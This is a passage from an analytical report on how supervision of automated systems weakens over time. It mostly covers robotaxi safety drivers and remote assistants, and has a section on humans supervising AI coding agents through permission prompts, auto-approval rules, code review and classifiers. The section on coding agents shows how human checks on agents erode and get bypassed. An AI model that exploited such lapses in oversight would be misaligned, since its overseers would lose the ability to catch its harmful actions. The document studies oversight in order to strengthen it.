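The backlog also affected people outside the company, in ways that a comparison of crash rates would not show. SFCTA reports that Waymo's hotline for firefighters and police was slow to answer, once taking almost an hour to respond. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

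Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the stalls an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, although the software generated the cars' requests for remote assistance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said the episode highlighted the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

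Waymo's explanation comes close to describing drift. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the fleet grew, the safeguard weakened without anyone changing it, because each extra car added to the number of requests that a single power cut could produce. Waymo must have hired assistants as it grew, but by December they could not handle all the confirmation requests that a fleet of that size would send in a large power cut. Waymo seems to have found this out only when one happened.

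Waymo responded by adding a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests for human checks. It also added an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests. The alert is a clear improvement. The reduction in checks is harder to judge, because Waymo's stated reason, that it is refining them "to match our current scale", explains why they became burdensome but does not show that they were unnecessary.

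Waymo could use its records to show whether the checks were needed. If assistants nearly always told the waiting car to go, the checks added little and removing most of them was sensible. If assistants told it to stay put even once in every 100 requests, a fleet that crosses 7,000 dark signals in a day without asking might make dozens of bad crossings. Waymo has published the number of crossings but not how often assistants told a car to stay put.

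A company can also preserve supervision by running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it tracks the workload of its remote staff in real time and, when they are too busy, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Running fewer cars gives up revenue, the opposite of what would be expected from a company under cost pressure. Zoox did not disclose the workload at which it acts, or whether it has ever taken cars off the road for this reason.

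Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative refused to give the stoppage figures at a hearing on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo published them voluntarily three weeks later, which raises the question of how much of this information is secret.

### Telling progress from drift

Now take an ordinary day, and suppose that a company doubles the number of cars per assistant from 20 to 40. With invented numbers, the same change can have quite different results:

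| | Before | Cars need much less help | Staff are busier | Staff hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Requests per car-hour | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Seconds per request | 90 | 90 | 90 | 56 |
| Load | 50% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

If the cars need much less help, the higher ratio of cars to assistants is progress, and the assistants have a little more slack than before. If the cars need only slightly less help, the assistants' load rises to 80%, so cars wait longer and a surge in requests causes trouble sooner.

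When assistants hurry, their load returns to 50% and waiting times look as good as ever. The only sign is that each answer takes 56 seconds instead of 90. Better tools could also make answers faster, so someone has to check the assistants' mistakes to find out whether they have stopped looking carefully.

The evidence from ordinary days suggests progress at Waymo. The company reports fewer requests per mile, and it has enough staff per car, on average, to give each car a fair amount of help. But Waymo gives no numbers to support the reported decline, and the school bus case in Austin shows that a quick reply can be wrong. Too little information about Tesla is public to judge either way.

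### What crash comparisons can and cannot add

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. It told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that critics call the data cherry-picked. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how closely the human drivers' roads, hours and weather match those of its cars.

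Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one such crash every five million miles. They would have about 25 in 127 million miles, and a 90% reduction would leave Waymo with two or three. If Waymo had three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and even 8.8 is 65% below the human figure. The true reduction could therefore differ from 90%, but Waymo's crash rate is very likely lower than that of human drivers, provided the comparison is fair.

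Tesla's million miles are too few to support a similar claim. On the same assumption, human drivers would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash, so a clean record would prove almost nothing. Minor crashes happen often enough to be informative sooner, but they are harder to compare because human drivers often do not report them. Tesla's announcement also gave a distance, not a crash rate.

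A low crash rate reflects both the car and its remote staff, so better software can hide worse assistance until the cars meet something the software cannot handle. Waymo's 127 million miles also accumulated over several years, while its fleet, software and staffing changed. The average crash rate over those years cannot show whether today's 43 cars per assistant is as safe as an earlier, lower ratio.

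A few records, broken down by month, would decide between the two readings:

- the number of assistants on duty and cars on the road at each hour
- requests per vehicle-hour, with a note of every software change that altered when cars ask
- how long the slowest 1% of requests waited, as well as the average
- how often assistants were wrong in cases that reviewers chose because the usual answer did not apply

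If requests fell faster than cars per assistant rose, and neither the longest waits nor errors increased, the companies would have good evidence that they need fewer people. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that it logs every exchange between an assistant and a car. So most of this information should already exist, and an independent auditor could examine it without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

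## Records from software work: supervising coding agents

Waymo keeps its logs private, but programmers also supervise automated systems, and researchers have studied some records of this work in detail. A coding agent is an AI language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, working through a series of steps by itself after a person types a request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that each request led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

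A user can approve each of a coding agent's actions before it happens, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. A colleague usually also reviews the finished code before it goes into the product. A safety driver supervises by interrupting, while a remote assistant who answers one question at a time is closer to a user approving single actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels of driving automation to AI agents in 2025, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

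### A target to double output

Programmers submit finished work as a pull request, a set of changes for colleagues to review and merge into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

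The average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. The requests also became longer, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Over the study, review changed too:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
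| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The growth in volume and the shares in the table together suggest that human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

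The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer may read code carefully and still approve it without comment, particularly if an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes. He and colleagues could count comments but could not measure how closely anyone had read the code.

Review also became slower, though the company-wide figures eventually stopped showing it. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same author. Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first edit to merging at the peak in 2025. That figure then fell because more work bypassed careful human review. Among pull requests with a human comment, the figure peaked at about 114 hours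 and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo a change after merging, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A steady merge rate is poor evidence of sound review, because a reviewer who approves everything will also have a very high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but they include only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

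Programmers also fix faults by adding new code. He and colleagues estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the faults were old or new. They found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored change than in the week after their other changes. The developers were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

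Better code can also hide worse review, just as better driving software can hide inattentive supervision. Even if the same share of faulty changes gets past review, a company that merges three times as many changes also merges three times as many faults. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and they accept that their measures could have missed slower harms.

The company replaced part of the lost protection with AI reviewers. This was planned removal only if someone had checked what those reviewers miss, and He and colleagues report no such check. The target was a count of merged pull requests, which rises whether or not anyone has read them, so it gave managers no reason to ask for a check.

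The case also does not isolate the effect of pressure. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The tools therefore probably produced most of the extra work, and the target may have mattered mainly by persuading people to adopt them. To separate the effects of the tools and the target, researchers would need to compare the company with a similar one that had the same tools but no target.

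### Reviewers under pressure

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at another company, a large multinational software firm, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. In the survey, 41% said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. This shortfall was more common than before AI-assisted coding for 47% of respondents and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of developers who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week.

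Only 9% of the people invited responded, and overloaded reviewers may have been keener to answer. Respondents may also misremember earlier years. Still, their answers agree with the logs from He's company, which did not depend on memory.

People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to it for help. Yet 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. They may be right, but people in driving simulators also rated their awareness higher with automation, even though they reacted later.

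Human review has also declined in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Among the most heavily automated of these, the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of the overall decline may come from newer projects that never had much review.

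Missing records can also make supervision look weaker than it is. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but notes that someone may have inspected them without leaving a comment.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how Claude Code users with different amounts of experience supervised the agent while it worked. All of them had signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, the product asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%.

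More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The rise in automatic approval looks like complacency, because users no longer check each action before it happens. Anthropic instead interprets it as a change in how users supervise. New users approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

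The interruption figures only modestly support this explanation. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before publication averaged about five a day, and such enthusiasts may have preferred to work this way from the start.

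A better argument for Anthropic's view is that approving each action may have offered little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could be appropriate if nearly every command is safe, so the company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no harm.

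Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own work. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. So experienced users who stopped approving each action probably gave up a weak safeguard. To show that interrupting works better, Anthropic would need to measure how many harmful actions users stop in time.

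Users have also gradually weakened the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Someone who writes such a rule to stop repeated prompts about one harmless script gives up far more protection than they probably intended. This is drift on a very small scale, and the effort gradient explains it well.

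Independent logs suggest that users remain active but miss certain problems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them publicly. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time, and objected to the agent's output after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so handing over the coding had not made them passive.

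Even so, code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in code written entirely by humans. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Users may object to problems they can see, such as a failed test or a misplaced button, but overlook a security flaw because the program still appears to work. An interruption rate can therefore stay steady while dangerous mistakes get through.

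### What carries over to vehicles

The company that He and colleagues studied had more work than its reviewers could handle, so it let some of the work bypass them. A robotaxi company can do the same by letting its software make more decisions without asking a person, as Waymo did with dark traffic signals. Counts of merged pull requests or trips do not measure how many mistakes people were catching.

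The experiment with dangerous commands also makes routine confirmation by remote assistants more plausible. It does not show how common such confirmation is, because assistants are trained and regularly checked, and could lose their jobs.

Programmers have time to correct most mistakes because they can test code before release, ask someone else to review it, and revert it later. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. Someone who notices after 30 seconds that an agent is editing the wrong file can usually undo the damage, but a safety driver may have two seconds to brake, and a collision can't be undone. Letting the system run and stepping in when needed is therefore a reasonable way to supervise most code. In a car, it works only if someone is watching at the right moment, and in driverless service nobody watches continuously.

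Most software mistakes do little harm, so light review can also be a rational choice. A company therefore can't use review rates from software to predict how closely safety drivers watch the road. Irreversible actions, such as leaking a password or deleting data that has no backup, are a closer comparison, but Anthropic estimated that they made up only 0.8% of agent actions through its programming interface.

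Code review can also affect vehicles directly. According to Anthropic, Nuro, one of the seven developers Senator Markey questioned, runs coding agents overnight and has its engineers review the resulting pull requests in the morning. Nothing in that account suggests that Nuro's reviewers are overloaded, and a developer can test new software in simulation before putting it in a car. But if reviewers started approving changes without reading them, a count of safety drivers and remote assistants would not show it.

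## How drift can be measured before an accident

Serious crashes are too rare for a company to rely on them to detect weakening supervision. Since 2021, companies have reported seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths to NHTSA, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Those are the totals for every developer in the country over about five years, so one company could easily have none even if its safety drivers had stopped watching.

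Deaths take even longer to accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, discusses a calculation that a test fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. At the usual rate on American roads, that distance would produce about 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover it. In the same thread, Koopman (2025) added that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and updates may arrive weekly.

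A company that wants an earlier warning has to measure supervision itself, which is one way to give workers the visible boundaries that Rasmussen recommended. Smooth operation is a poor substitute, because a robotaxi service that completes 99% of its trips may still have nobody checking its remote assistants' answers. The nuclear industry argued in the 1980s that a plant with few shutdowns was probably safe, because faulty equipment causes shutdowns. Rasmussen replied in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that smooth production is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

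### What to record

Useful measures fall into four groups: attention, load, escalation and oversight. Each can change for harmless reasons, so a company also needs to record other likely causes of a change.

| Group | What is recorded | Change that suggests drift | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time with eyes off the road | Rises over several months | New camera software, or a new screen that drivers have to read |
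| Attention | Planted events missed | Share rises | Harder events |
| Attention | Time to take over | Lengthens | Faults that develop more slowly |
| Load | Hours worked and breaks taken | Longer shifts, skipped breaks | A few weeks of staff illness |
| Load | Vehicles per person at the busiest hour | Rises faster than the need for help falls | A badly timed delivery of new cars |
| Load | Wait for the slowest 1% of requests | Lengthens | A storm, power cut or network fault |
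| Escalation | Problems reported per 1,000 hours | Falls while the problems continue | Software fixes |
| Escalation | Time to answer a report | Lengthens | Problems that are harder to diagnose |
| Escalation | Share of safety recommendations overruled | Rises, especially near a launch | New staff who report trivial things |
| Escalation | Tests stopped for safety | Falls to almost none | Better software or easier routes |
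| Oversight | Checks done, as a share of checks planned | Falls | A plan that was too ambitious |

Cameras can record where a driver's eyes point, but a person can face the road and take in very little of it. Planted events test whether the driver notices what is there. On public streets, a company can light a small lamp at the edge of the windscreen and time the driver's response. Hazards such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car can be staged on a closed course. Remote assistants are easier to test, because the company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into their live requests. The assistants must not be able to tell which scenes are recordings, or the test will only measure how carefully they work when they know someone is checking.

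A safety driver's average takeover time can improve while supervision gets worse, because missed faults have no takeover time. Suppose a driver responds to eight faults in one second each and to two awkward ones in four seconds each, for an average of 1.6 seconds. If the driver misses the awkward ones a few months later, the average falls to one second. The company therefore has to find missed faults by replaying the car's sensor data, and report them beside the average.

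Load is the easiest group to measure, since payroll and dispatch systems already hold most of the figures. Thresholds are harder to find. The California State Assembly's paper explains that remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit, so a company that uses them has to set its own limit.

One escalation measure, the share of recommendations that managers overrule, can improve because staff raise fewer concerns. If managers reject 10 of 40 requests to stop a test, the rate is 25%. If staff then learn to ask only when the danger is obvious, managers might reject 1 of 8. The rate has halved, but staff have made 32 fewer requests, and nobody knows whether the concerns they didn't raise were sound.

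Rasmussen also observed that a successful risk-management programme has no visible results, so it is among the first things an organisation cuts under economic pressure. Counting checks makes such a cut visible. It also provides the total needed to calculate a violation rate, which Uber lacked in Tempe because it recorded only the video checks that found a violation.

Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding hidden failures sooner than from making them rarer. Suppose a cabin camera fails once a year and nobody notices for 90 days. It is then out of action about 25% of the time. Halving the number of failures would reduce that to about 12%, while checking the camera weekly would reduce it to 2% or less.

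### Safety performance indicators under UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to include safety performance indicators (SPIs) in their safety cases. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, used to test a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety argument needs repair. Smooth cornering is an ordinary performance measure unless the safety case depends on it.

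The threshold also has to come from the safety case. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects, which may be acceptable or dangerous depending on what the car's other sensors detect. The same applies to a safety driver who looks away 2% of the time.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines what the standard expects when an indicator crosses its threshold. The company has to find the cause, then change the safety case, the vehicle or the way it operates the fleet. It might reduce speeds, close an area or, in an extreme case, ground every car. The standard requires leading indicators, which move before serious harm occurs, as well as lagging indicators such as crash counts.

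Here is one indicator for a safety driver and one for remote assistance. Both are invented examples:

| | Safety driver | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Safety drivers watch the road as closely as the safety case assumes | Remote assistants recognise a school bus with its signals on |
| Measure | Clips showing inattention, out of 200 random clips a week | Wrong answers to recorded scenes of such buses, mixed into live requests |
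| Threshold | No more than 9 | None in the latest 300 scenes |
| Required response | Add a second person to each car from the next shift, find the cause, and return to one only after a safety manager signs a revised assessment | Make cars wait for the bus whatever the assistant answers, until the company has found the cause and reopened the safety case |

The remote assistance threshold is strict, because a single mistake in 300 scenes breaks it. Assistants who are wrong 1% of the time have a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 scenes. But assistants who are wrong only once in 1,000 scenes would also break the threshold about 26% of the time. A false alarm makes some cars wait longer behind buses, which is much less serious than cars driving past children.

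Meeting the threshold is weaker evidence about a claim than breaching it. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else would pass the clip review every week. They also note that a large safety case has too many claims to give every one an indicator. For both reasons, they propose indicators that check the other indicators, including one that records every serious loss that no lower-level indicator had warned about. If such cases accumulate, the company is measuring the wrong things.

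An alarm can also come too late. Ratiu and colleagues note that how quickly a company has to respond depends on the size of its fleet. Suppose a weakness in supervision causes one injury per million miles and takes three and a half weeks to detect. In that time, it would cause about 0.25 injuries on average in a test fleet that covers 70,000 miles a week, and 14 in a fleet that covers 4 million. A company that keeps the same indicator while its fleet grows accepts more harm before each alarm, even if the indicator works as designed.

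Under UL 4600, companies should also consider whether a software update requires new indicators, and should link each measurement to the software version that produced it. Otherwise, in an average across versions, safety gains from new software can hide a decline in driver attention.

### A control chart for inattention

A control chart plots a count week by week, with an alarm line that chance alone should rarely cross. Take the safety driver indicator above, and suppose that 2% of clips normally show inattention. Reviewers would then expect 4 such clips in a sample of 200, but the count varies from week to week. If the clips are independent, the probability of at least 10 is:

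P(10 or more) = 1 − the sum, for *k* = 0 to 9, of C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*)

Here *p* is the share of driving time with inattention, and C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clips from 200. If *p* is 2%, the chance of an alarm in a given week is 0.75%, or one false alarm in about two and a half years. If *p* is 4%, the weekly chance is 28%. The alarm then takes just over three and a half weeks on average (1/0.28), with about a 10% chance of no alarm in the first seven weeks.

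Now suppose the company cuts the review to 20 clips. An alarm at 10 would be useless, because even at double the usual inattention the expected count is 0.8. The company has to choose a lower line:

| Clips a week | Alarm at | Weekly chance of a false alarm at 2% | Weekly chance of an alarm at 4% | Average time to an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | 28% | 3.6 weeks |
| 20 | 3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 23 weeks |
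| 20 | 2 | 6.0% | 19% | 5.3 weeks |

If reviewers watch 20 clips a week, with the same rate of false alarms, they take more than five months to detect drift. Setting the alarm at 2 speeds up detection but causes a false alarm about every four months, and managers may learn to ignore it. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, watching 200 takes an hour and 40 minutes, so the smaller review saves 90 minutes a week. A manager who sees only the time saved could easily approve the smaller review, and the slower detection might go unnoticed because reviewers would still submit a chart every Monday.

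The chart also depends on keeping the 2% baseline fixed. Suppose inattention creeps up to 3%, and the company recalculates the baseline from recent weeks. To keep false alarms as rare as before, it would raise the alarm line from 10 clips to 13. If inattention then reaches 4%, the weekly chance of an alarm is 6% instead of 28%, and detection takes about 17 weeks. A staffing limit that rises to match practice works the same way. A company can update the baseline for a good reason, such as a new definition of inattention, but it should record the reason and keep plotting the old line.

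A single count above the threshold does not prove that drivers have changed. Koopman and Kane describe a similar difficulty with an incident that the safety case allows once per 100 million kilometres. When one happens, the company has to check the whole fleet's history to judge whether it was the expected one or part of a trend. With clips, the company can draw an extra sample the same day. It can also add up each week's excess over 4, which usually reveals a small lasting increase sooner than waiting for one very bad week.

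A fleet average can hide differences between drivers. If 2% of clips show a driver looking away, all 100 drivers might do so occasionally, or two of them might hardly watch the road at all. A weekly sample of 200 clips provides two per driver, or eight over four weeks. Uber's driver looked down 34% of the time before the Tempe crash. A driver who did so that often would have a 96% chance of being seen looking down in at least one of eight clips. Four weeks of modest checking would therefore very probably have exposed her behaviour, provided it was habitual and reviewers examined the results for each driver.

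### What California's disengagement reports measured

For years, the main public figures on supervised driving came from California's disengagement reports. Companies testing there had to tell the DMV each year how far their cars had driven autonomously and how often the technology failed or a driver had to take over for safety. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure available to the American public.

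Disengagement rates were a poor guide to a company's safety. In the 2020 reports, Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise 28,520, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The two figures differed by only 5%, but the programmes later turned out differently.

Large changes within one company are also hard to interpret. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treated as a bad sign. The change was too large to be chance, since Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025 and would have had about 77 at its 2024 rate. But harder routes, new equipment or an instruction to drivers to take over sooner could each have caused the increase, and earlier takeovers would have made testing safer.

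The reports had a worse defect as a measure of drift, because an inattentive driver improves the score. If a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles, a driver who catches 99 of them records 1,010 miles per disengagement, while a driver who catches only 90 records 1,111. The second driver's score is 10% higher even though that driver missed ten times as many mistakes.

The causes companies gave were also difficult to compare. Researchers working for the federal transport department sorted disengagements into categories such as mapping errors and faulty object detection, but they had to infer each cause from the tester's own description (U.S. DOT, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS*, 2024). Some companies were missing entirely, including Tesla, which recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running (Goytia, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year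 of Zero CA Test Miles*, 2026).

The disengagement reports California DMV (2026) released in February may be the last to cover a full year. They include more than 9 million test miles, nearly half of them with no driver in the car. Rules adopted in April ended this reporting because, in the DMV's view, it provided no meaningful insight into safety. The reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures.

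In their place, companies must report mileage and three kinds of event. Hard braking is the most useful addition for a test programme, because sensors can record it whether or not anyone is paying attention. A vehicle brakes hard when it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The rule covers only vehicles with testing permits on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so it excludes commercial robotaxi service.

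Companies still need only report a system failure when the test driver takes over in response, so a failure that the driver misses may go unreported. Immobilisation reports record how long a car blocked a lane and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, but only if someone had to retrieve or drive it. They would omit a car that waited 40 minutes for a remote assistant and then moved off. Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages during San Francisco's power cut, probably only the 63 or so in which people had to retrieve the car would count.

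### Surveys of safety culture

Cameras and logs can't show whether a safety driver is afraid to report a problem, so companies have to ask. UL 4600 highly recommends that they measure safety culture, according to Ratiu and colleagues, but survey results can be unreliable when many drivers don't reply. Suppose half of a company's drivers return a survey and 90% of those say they feel free to stop a test. If nothing is known about the others, the share of all drivers who would say so could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Drivers who distrust their managers are probably less likely to reply.

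Answers to questions about events are easier to check than answers to questions about values. The company can compare its takeover logs with the number of drivers who answer yes to "Did you see anything last month that you did not report?" An outside organisation should collect the answers, so that drivers can admit a lapse without telling their employer.

A yearly survey held just after a launch measures staff's relief as much as the company's safety culture. Short monthly surveys would show whether answers worsen as a deadline approaches, though people tire of answering and response rates may fall. A falling response rate could also mean that staff no longer expect anyone to act on their answers.

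### How targets corrupt the figures

A manager whose bonus depends on a safety figure can improve it by reducing either the danger or the reporting of it. Suppose drivers have 50 near misses in a quarter and report 80% of them, or 40. The company then rewards teams that file few reports. The next quarter, drivers have 60 near misses but report only 40% of them, or 24. Safety appears to have improved because reports fell by 40%, but near misses actually rose by 20%.

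Low incident counts have misled other industries. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reviews a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 that found a strong negative correlation (−0.82) between reported incidents and deaths. Construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher death rates. Research on airlines also found a higher risk of death for passengers on airlines that reported fewer incidents. The Macondo oil well blew out in 2010, killing 11 people, after the company had recorded six years without incidents.

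These results don't fully justify Dekker and Pitzer's conclusion that the idea of preventing major accidents by preventing minor ones has little or no empirical support. Both studies counted reports, so their data can't distinguish places with few incidents from places where people didn't report them. If underreporting explains the pattern, minor incidents might still be good warnings when people record them honestly. The findings do show that it is dangerous to treat a low number of reports, by itself, as evidence of safety.

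A company can check whether drivers are failing to report problems by comparing their reports with automatically recorded data, such as hard braking. If hard braking stays at 50 events a month while drivers' reports fall from 40 to 20, the drivers are probably reporting fewer of the problems they see. If both fall, the software may have improved. Rewarding drivers for reports can have the opposite effect, producing so many minor complaints, about seat heaters for example, that the company misses a serious warning.

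Targets can also distort measurements that look objective. A manager who must keep inattentive clips below 10 might tell reviewers to ignore glances under three seconds. A second reviewer from outside the department would reveal such a change by scoring some of the same clips. Reviewers can meet a target to complete every planned check by spending only ten seconds on each, so someone has to add a few clips of known inattention, without telling the reviewers, and see whether they catch them.

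Adding more indicators does not always help. Dekker and Pitzer note that BP warned in 2008, two years before Macondo, that its risk processes had become too numerous and complicated to manage well. A small test programme would probably learn more from 200 honestly scored clips a week than from a dashboard of all eleven measures that nobody is responsible for reading.

### What companies published in 2025 and 2026

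Companies published far more about their vehicles than about the people supervising them. In the year before the June 2026 briefing by the California State Assembly, they reported 927 crashes to NHTSA. The public could also see disengagements and test mileage in California, Waymo's total numbers of cars and assistants, and its count of stopped cars during the power cut. Companies kept their rates of remote assistance secret. No developer appears to have published how often its safety drivers looked away, how long it took to answer the slowest requests for assistance in an ordinary month, or how many planned checks it carried out.

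Regulators may soon see more of how companies measure safety. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explained that applicants for testing permits would have to supply measures for evaluating each safety claim, which is close to a requirement in the UL 4600 standard. After companies commented on the draft, the DMV settled for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, rather than all the evidence itself. It can still request information about particular incidents.

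From July 2026, California also requires remote staff who know the vehicle's situation to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. A company could meet this rule by moving its best people to the emergency line and letting cars wait longer for help, so the DMV would need response times for both emergency calls and the cars' requests to know whether supervision had improved.

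## What prevents drift, and how well it works

A company that finds its safety drivers looking away more often can put a second person in the car, shorten shifts, or give someone the power to stop the tests. Each of these measures costs money every week, so the commercial pressure that weakened supervision also discourages fixing it. No developer appears to have published a controlled trial of any of them, and most of the useful evaluations come from trucks, railways, aviation and airport security.

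### A second person in the car

A rule requiring two people per car counters the pressure to save money by employing only one. SAE International's road-testing guidance, J3018, recommends a crew of two, but it applies only while someone sits in the driver's seat. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE, added guidance on how to select, train and oversee safety drivers. Both documents are voluntary and reflect expert agreement rather than trial results.

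American railways have argued about crew size for longer than robotaxi developers have. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum but conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person trains were less safe. Most American trains already carried two people, so there was little to compare them with. The agency dropped the proposal in 2019, then adopted a two-person rule with exceptions in 2024. A robotaxi developer could get an answer much faster by randomly assigning one-person and two-person crews for a month and comparing clips from the cabin cameras.

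A second person helps more if the two get distracted independently. Suppose each of them misses 10% of hazards. If their lapses are independent, both miss only 1% of hazards. But if half of the driver's lapses happen while the two are chatting and neither is watching, both miss more than 5%.

A company can therefore lose most of the benefit of a second crew member without removing anyone, for example by giving that person so much to type that they rarely look up. Airlines face a similar problem, and they assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor and call out anything wrong. A test crew could work the same way, with the second person naming hazards aloud. The cabin recording would then show whether the calls became rarer.

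### Shift limits

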